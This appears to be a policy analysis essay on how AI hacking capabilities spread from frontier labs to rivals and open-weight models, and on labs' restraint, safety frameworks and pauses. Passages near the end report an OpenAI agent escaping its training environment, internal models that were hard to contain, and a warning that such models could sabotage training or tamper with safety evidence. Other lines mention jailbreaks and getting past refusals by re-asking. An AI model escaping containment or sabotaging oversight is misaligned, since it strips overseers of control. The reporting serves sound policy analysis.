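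Stable Diffusion used a method that researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had published in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so it was not really a copy. The training pictures came from LAION, a public list of links to billions of web images, and OpenAI had itself released the component that interprets the user's words. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the computing cost at about $600,000. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. It credited better safeguards, but competition is an obvious further reason.

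OpenAI held back its Voice Engine model when people could already buy voice cloning elsewhere. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, described the model, which imitates a voice from a 15-second recording. The company had developed it in late 2022 and was sharing it with a handful of partners, but was worried about impersonation in an election year. ElevenLabs, a start-up with $2 million in early funding, had opened a voice cloning service in January 2023. Within days, people on the forum 4chan were using it to make celebrities' voices say abusive things.

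A year after announcing Voice Engine, OpenAI had still not released it widely. This restraint lasted longer than the other two, but it could have delayed the availability of voice cloning by a few weeks at most. It may have limited how many people used voice cloning, since OpenAI could have added the feature to ChatGPT, which had far more users than ElevenLabs.

None of these entrants needed much money. Two students borrowed $50,000 worth of computing, and the start-ups spent sums that an ordinary investor could provide. The most capable models of 2026 cost far more to train, so companies that hold them back might have more time before others match them.

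### One model, two kinds of access

Hacking is the capability that labs have guarded most closely in 2026. Software contains mistakes called vulnerabilities, and an attacker who finds one can sometimes write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to take control of a computer. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers as much as it helps whoever runs the software to repair them.

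On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day), announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

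In June Anthropic released the next version as two products that use the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic placed classifiers in front of Fable, which are separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered the switch.

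This arrangement is roughly the reverse of customer refusal. Microsoft sold facial recognition to everyone except US police departments, while Anthropic sells the full hacking ability only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic also loses less than a firm that withholds a whole product, because nearly all of Fable's customers get nearly all of the model. By the reasoning that applied to Microsoft, restraint that gives up so little should last longer, though it reveals less about how much Anthropic would give up.

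Its weak point is that the dangerous ability is still in the model that everyone can use. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on any subject, and found none. But a jailbreak soon led the US government to impose export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

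The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Fable still blocks most biology research and tasks such as writing exploits, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version in early tests. Large business customers can also have Mythos scan their code without joining the vetting programme. Anthropic has thus widened access steadily since April, which it attributes to better safeguards. Rivals were catching up over the same months, so the dates alone can't show how much competition contributed.

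### How soon other labs drew level

OpenAI took less than a month to match Mythos Preview. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that takes 32 steps to take over a small company's network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed the attack. With only ten runs each, the difference is too small to show which of the two is better.

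Anthropic then moved ahead again. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no other model had completed.

The figures in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest a similar gap in November. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, about the same as Mythos 5.1. The comparison is rough because the two labs used different sets of tasks.

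Anthropic's own cheaper models have also been catching up with its restricted ones. In a test with its safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations, rediscovered 78.3 percent. A lab that wants to keep a fixed level of hacking ability from the public therefore has to put safeguards on more and more of its products.

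### How soon anyone could download it

A capability becomes freely available when a follower matches it in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, rather than in a model with restricted access. The leading makers of open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, one day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

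Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a separate test with 41 Chrome browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of them on average.

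Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the model most likely to have matched Mythos Preview. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. That beat even Mythos 5, though GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos 5 on two tests of writing exploits. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds and writes about open models, judged that it had crossed the threshold "by all measures". The model's weights were public by about early September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

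*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back the model's weights to evaluate their safety because of its hacking ability. Z.ai planned to wait roughly two weeks. That is short, but it resembles the response of groups that copied GPT-2 in 2019 and also copied some of OpenAI's caution.

Other measurements put the followers at somewhat different distances:

| Measured by | Model | Ability tested | Months behind |
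|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General, several tests combined | 4 on average |

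The first figure comes from CAISI, and the last two from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Barry measured hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while Epoch AI measures general ability in a separate index.

How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the earlier Chinese models, was depended heavily on the test. It was five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on the long simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months before it, which had not been the best of its time.

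One reason for the difference is that small failures accumulate over a long task. If a model completes each of 32 steps 98.5 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack in 62 percent of runs (0.985³²). At 93 percent a step, it finishes in only 10 percent. These rates are invented, but the results are close to what the best American models and Kimi K3 achieved. A follower can look nearly level on single steps and still be far less dangerous on its own, and a modest improvement on each step can quickly close most of that gap.

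All these lags are measured from one public release to another. If a lab finishes a model and waits three months to announce it, the measured lag shrinks by three months, even though its rivals did not catch up any sooner.

### What the months were worth

Anthropic's delay let Glasswing partners repair software before attackers had an equally good tool. Google's delay in releasing face search had no such purpose, because people couldn't change their faces in the meantime. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had found bugs at roughly twice the rate of the previous version, so many still remained.

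People disagree about whether the months were enough. In early autumn Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, along with reports of large thefts, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry changes how it handles software.

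The October disclosures are weak evidence about open-weight models, because both defenders and attackers disclose vulnerabilities and both can use closed models. Epoch AI did use GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic of such releases quoted in the same article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. If so, a five-month lag helps Mozilla much more than it helps hospitals.

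### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model how AI capabilities spread. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls over time because chips provide more computing power per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. More actors can then afford to reach that level, which the researchers call the access effect. The same savings also let the leader train a better model than before for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

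Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and the cost of matching the result halves every year. After t years it is

cost = $100 million × 2⁻ᵗ

and an actor with a budget of B million dollars can afford it after log₂(100/B) years. The right-hand column below shows what a leader that still spends $100 million a run gets by that time, expressed as what the same run would have cost at the start.

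| Follower's budget | Years until it can match the original run | Leader's new run, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 | $200 million |
| $10 million | 3.3 | $1 billion |
| $1 million | 6.6 | $10 billion |
| $100,000 | 10 | $100 billion |

In this example, the follower with $10 million stays a factor of ten behind the leader. If the leader also doubles its spending every year, it will spend $1 billion a run after 3.3 years, and the gap will be a factor of a hundred. So a dangerous capability can reach small actors on schedule even as the leading labs move further ahead of them.

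GPT-2 fits the falling cost curve well. Training a model of its quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026, according to a measurement by the engineer Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. But the Brown students copied GPT-2 within six months at about the original price, because it was already low enough for someone to lend them what they needed.

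Falling costs alone also cannot explain the short lags of 2026. If costs halve every year, a company that matches the leader's model six months later would have to spend about 71 percent as much as the leader did. If it spent only a tenth as much, costs would have to fall a hundredfold a year for it to match the model in that time. Either the Chinese companies spend nearly as much on each model as the American labs do, or they save effort in ways this calculation leaves out, such as learning from published research, hiring people who know the methods, or copying.

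Pilz and colleagues also point out that leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Face search has one, because once a program finds the right person in nearly every search, a better program adds little. Clearview could therefore become about as good as any competitor and remain so. Hacking has no such obvious limit, and defenders may answer each improvement in attack with one of their own. A lead in hacking is therefore valuable for longer, provided defenders get the better model and use it.

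### Copying answers and renting chips

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower still needs a capable model to start with, but with examples of good reasoning to copy, it has much less to work out for itself.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much of the followers' speed it explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US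 official called it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their account, since the US government was about to tighten its controls on China and the developers would like credit for their own work.

If followers rely heavily on distillation, a leader's safeguards should leave gaps in their abilities, because they can't learn from answers the leader's model never gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits. Fable also has a classifier that detects distillation attempts and passes them to the older model. Such gaps need not last, however. Z.ai expected only modest gains when it added training data on finding vulnerabilities to GLM-5.3, but as training went on, the model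 began to form multi-step exploit plans.

The US government has also tried to limit the followers' computing power. Export rules already kept the best American chips out of China, so Chinese labs rented them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models would double to a year or more if it entirely lost access to advanced chips abroad.

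In the earlier example, doubling what a follower pays for computing adds exactly one year to its wait, whatever its budget. The rule's real effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how many data centres evade it, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge either. The rule also doesn't affect models that are already public.

### Entry into face search and into frontier AI

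The two fields differ most clearly in capital. Clearview probably built a working product with about $1 million plus its co-founder's money. Z.ai is a follower but hardly a small entrant. It had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, and investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026.

High costs limit the number of companies that could release a capability, so in principle each company's restraint matters more. If five actors each have a 5 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent, and a promise by one of them not to release lowers it to 19 percent. With 20 actors, the same promise lowers the chance by only about two points. But this calculation assumes that every actor is reluctant to release. Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights as a regular part of their business, and once one such company has the capability, a release is nearly certain.

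After that release, others need hardly any capital to use the capability. Every new face search company had to gather its own photos, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 already trained and pay only to run it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices could push the leakage rate above 1, since an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

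**Data** is partly available to newcomers in both fields. Like Clearview, AI labs began with the public web, so a follower can collect much of the same text. Specialised material, such as worked examples of finding vulnerabilities, is harder to get, and distillation is one way to get it.

Google published the design of its matching program but let nobody use its face search. Frontier labs now publish little about how they train their best models, but they sell access to them, and competitors can learn something from every answer. A lab can prevent this by withholding a model completely, but it then loses the revenue and whatever good the model would have done. Vetting customers partly prevents it, because the lab has fewer customers and knows who they are.

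A product can be recalled or restricted only while somebody controls the service. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users in June. An Illinois court could order Clearview to shut out private companies because every search passed through Clearview's own system. Nobody has that control over open weights once they are released. When Runway removed a version of Stable Diffusion from its Hugging Face page in 2024, copies stayed available elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks covers certain closed models and, according to The Next Web, reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

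## What frontier labs can do when a rival may release

Frontier labs have written voluntary rules for handling dangerous models, and several of these already account for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. The rules list the capabilities a lab regards as dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with those capabilities. The 2020 pledges on facial recognition were much simpler, and none of them depended on what NEC or Clearview did.

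### Clauses about rivals

In the April 2025 update to its rules, called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

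The clause depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what others already offer. If anybody can download a model that writes exploits, a lab that blocks its own model from writing them protects fewer people than it used to and still loses customers. The clause drew criticism immediately. Fortune (2025) sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

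The clause may not survive in its 2025 form. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 rules, so the clause was apparently in force while OpenAI prepared Astra for release.

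In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every lab with similar models adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a careless release. Google DeepMind could hold off on adopting safeguards simply because other labs had not adopted them.

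Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, defines danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, and Meta needs no exception to its rules. If this test is read literally, two companies that released equally dangerous models on the same day could each argue that their own model did not uniquely enable an attack, because the other company's model also made it possible.

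### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

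Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished. Second, politics had moved against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that later models would need were beyond any single company. RAND, a research institute, had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

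The policy itself gives more weight to competition. According to the policy, if one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

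Anthropic also conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had done the company any harm, which suggests that it expected the harm to be serious. But it did so openly and explained why, whereas IBM kept the wording of its 2020 pledge and applied it more narrowly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He summed up one of their worries as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The complaint returned in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The Center counted more than 1,000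 signatures within a week. The signatories include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Some of Anthropic's promises still depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
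| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case that most resembles face search, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. This kind of race is also likely. If each of five competitors independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful, all five are careful only 59 percent of the time.

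Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the April revision clarified that the company is still free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, so it does not replace the promise.

### How one relaxation can license the next

A marginal-risk clause that seems reasonable for one lab can allow a large combined increase in risk when several labs have one. Suppose that after a careless release the risk from all AI systems together stands at 100 units, and that each lab regards an increase of up to 10 percent as too small to matter. The first lab relaxes its safeguards and the total rises to 110. The second lab measures its increase from 110 and raises the total to 121. After eight such decisions the total is 214, though every lab stayed within its own limit. If the labs had all measured from the original 100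 and shared a single allowance of 10 units, the total would have stopped at 110.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards. Suppose three labs block 99 percent of harmful requests and a careless newcomer blocks 60 percent. If all three adopt OpenAI's condition, none may drop to 60 percent, but each could still go from letting through 1 percent of harmful requests to almost 40 percent. The least careful company in the industry, which in face search would have been PimEyes, would then set the minimum for everybody, and an even more careless one could lower it again.

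Labs can also misjudge one another, because they see their rivals' safeguards only from outside. A lab with three rivals and a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging each one careless has a 27 percent chance of making at least one such mistake. If it then relaxes its own safeguards, the other labs have a real reason to relax theirs. OpenAI has promised to confirm the facts and announce any change, which should catch some of these mistakes.

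Anthropic's procedure makes it harder to justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The procedure doesn't prevent standards from falling step by step, but it would let outsiders see this happening and track the total change.

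### Holding back alone

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic declined to promise a pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the time was mainly for improving the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei may extend the delay in January if he is not satisfied with progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

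OpenAI had done something similar in September, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, in its words, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A lab that holds back alone needs nobody's agreement and can start the same day. It may also set an example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like its own within months of the first one, and that laws in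 California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish such frameworks.

This is better evidence of influence than anything the 2020 pledges produced, since the smaller vendors kept selling facial recognition. But it is evidence about publishing a policy, and a lab gives up very little by doing that. Nobody has shown that one lab's decision to stop training makes another lab stop.

Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the example Anthropic sets for other labs is good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's "race to the top" also draws those labs into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade if the "top" is still inadequate.

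Like Microsoft's refusal to sell to police, the two pauses probably did little harm to the companies that made them. OpenAI has not said how far its pause set it back against competitors. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors welcomed the six-week pause, it does not show that Anthropic would accept a long one that they disliked.

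### Would somebody less careful take the lead?

The usual objection to a lab holding back alone is that a less careful lab would take its place. Amodei applies this to countries as well as companies, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Whether restraint backfires depends on the leakage rate and on how much more harm each replacement does, as with police customers who switch to another vendor.

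For a new capability, leakage depends mostly on timing. If rivals have nothing comparable at first but replace everything the lab is holding back once they catch up, the leakage rate is the share of the holding period left when they do.

| Lab holds back for | Rivals catch up after | Leakage rate | How harmful rivals must be for restraint to backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 5 months | 0 | It cannot backfire |
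| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.33 | More than 3 times as harmful |
| 12 months | 5 months | 0.58 | More than 1.7 times as harmful |
| 12 months | 1 month | 0.92 | More than 1.1 times as harmful |

The objection is therefore weak against a short pause and much stronger against a long one. Both catch-up times are realistic, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in under a month and the first comparable open-weight model took about five months. The kind of rival matters too. OpenAI has its own safeguards, and it would be hard to show that its models do three times as much harm as Anthropic's. An open-weight model could easily do that much more harm, because users can train away its refusals. But attackers whom Anthropic's classifiers block already have every reason to use an open model, so a pause by Anthropic can't push them towards one.

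Every lab can object that if it withdrew, its customers would go to less careful rivals, but this cannot be true of every lab. If labs differ in how careful they are, one of them is the least careful, and its withdrawal would reduce harm even if its rivals took all its customers. Labs are poor judges of their own position. When Brad Smith warned about responsible companies leaving the market, Amazon was one of the companies leaving, and its program was less well tested than NEC's.

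The arithmetic leaves out what a lab loses by falling behind permanently. Anthropic argues that it would have less influence on policy and could do less safety research, which needs access to the most capable models. This is the better version of the argument, but it applies to a lag of years rather than six weeks. Amodei also weakens it by writing in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

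### Holding back if others do

A lab loses much less by stopping if it expects its rivals to stop too. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

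Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious labs will be left behind. Caution takes resources even when nobody pauses. For instance, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, and a rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing for something else.

The more rivals a lab has, the more it has to trust each of them to hold back. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each lab then does best by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Now suppose a lab has four rivals, and a release by any one of them removes the benefit of holding back. For a 50 percent chance that all four hold back, each has to be about 84 percent likely to do so (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

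The labs would also need a way to measure what they were limiting. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next,

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

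A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in two, its perplexity is 2. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that a lab agrees not to go below.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's record of loss, which labs rarely disclose. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs measure it after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems by rewarding good results. Two models with the same loss can therefore end up with very different abilities. A lab that had reached the limit could shift its computing to reinforcement learning and keep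 making its models more capable. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

His objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but less convincing against combining it with other tests, which Pachocki had also proposed. A larger gap in the proposal is that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Google's 2018 promise on facial recognition was just as hard for outsiders to check, because it did not name the questions it referred to.

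Facial recognition also gives some idea of how many companies would join an agreement. In June 2020, a few prominent firms under the same public pressure quickly acted together, but less famous vendors that depended on the business did not follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might well agree on limits. Z.ai and Moonshot, which routinely release weights, would be harder to persuade, and requiring every lab to join would let either one block the agreement.

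### What competition law allows

Antitrust law restricts what labs can promise one another. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If competitors agreed to withhold products or slow their development, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in some trade should take the argument to Congress.

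A company may still decide on its own to hold back, even if it expects its rivals to do the same, as the three facial recognition firms seem to have done in June 2020. Competitors may also lobby together for a law. They can generally share safety research and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use the meetings to agree on prices or launch dates.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt individually, which is legally safer than signing a contract. But a public offer to stop if others stop can still look like an invitation to collude. The law is therefore a good reason for labs to involve the government in setting any limits, though it does little to excuse a lab that could hold back alone and prefers not to.

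### Giving defenders a head start

Labs can also accept that a capability will spread and use the time before it does. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Once a frontier model can do something, she argues, the cost of matching it keeps falling, so a government that wanted to stop the spread would have to control more and more people and computers. She proposes that society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability.

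Anthropic's Project Glasswing works in this way.

A buffer before a rival's release helps only organizations that can repair their software in time. In an invented example, a software company repairs half of its remaining flaws every month, while a hospital takes a year to repair half of its own. After a five-month lag, the company has 3 percent of its flaws left and the hospital has 75 percent. Giving the hospital the model earlier would make little difference if it lacks the staff to install repairs. A lab that wants to help hospitals may do more good by paying for that work, or by giving the firms that supply hospital software early access to the model.

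Face search had at least a year or two between FindFace and Clearview when websites could have blocked scraping and legislators could have passed consent laws, but almost nobody used that time. Glasswing has an advantage because its defenders were chosen and given a task.

Vetting is the other weak point. Clearview checked its users very loosely while it was trying to grow, and a lab under the same pressure could relax its own checks. Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word that better safeguards justify the wider access to Mythos.

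### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at the labs want to go further and release nothing. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

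A lab that keeps a model to itself prevents outsiders from misusing it. It also stops competitors from distilling the model, which may delay them in catching up. Google and Facebook got several years of this kind of protection by withholding face search, at least for their own tools.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is the main objection to withholding release and a good one. Google's face search had no effect while unused, but labs use their internal models to write code and help design the next models. Anthropic's scaling policy warns that such a model could sabotage the training of later systems or tamper with the evidence people use to judge their safety. OpenAI's agent escaped during training, with no customer involved. A lab that released nothing could also use its best models to extend its lead, and the public would have little idea how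 far ahead it was.

Secrecy is a problem, as it was with face search, where the public learned of Facebook's unreleased tools only from journalists. Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will cover any internal model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement, and that it will publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. It also lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These arrangements would matter more if labs stopped releasing their best models, because outsiders could no longer test the models themselves.

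### Binding rules

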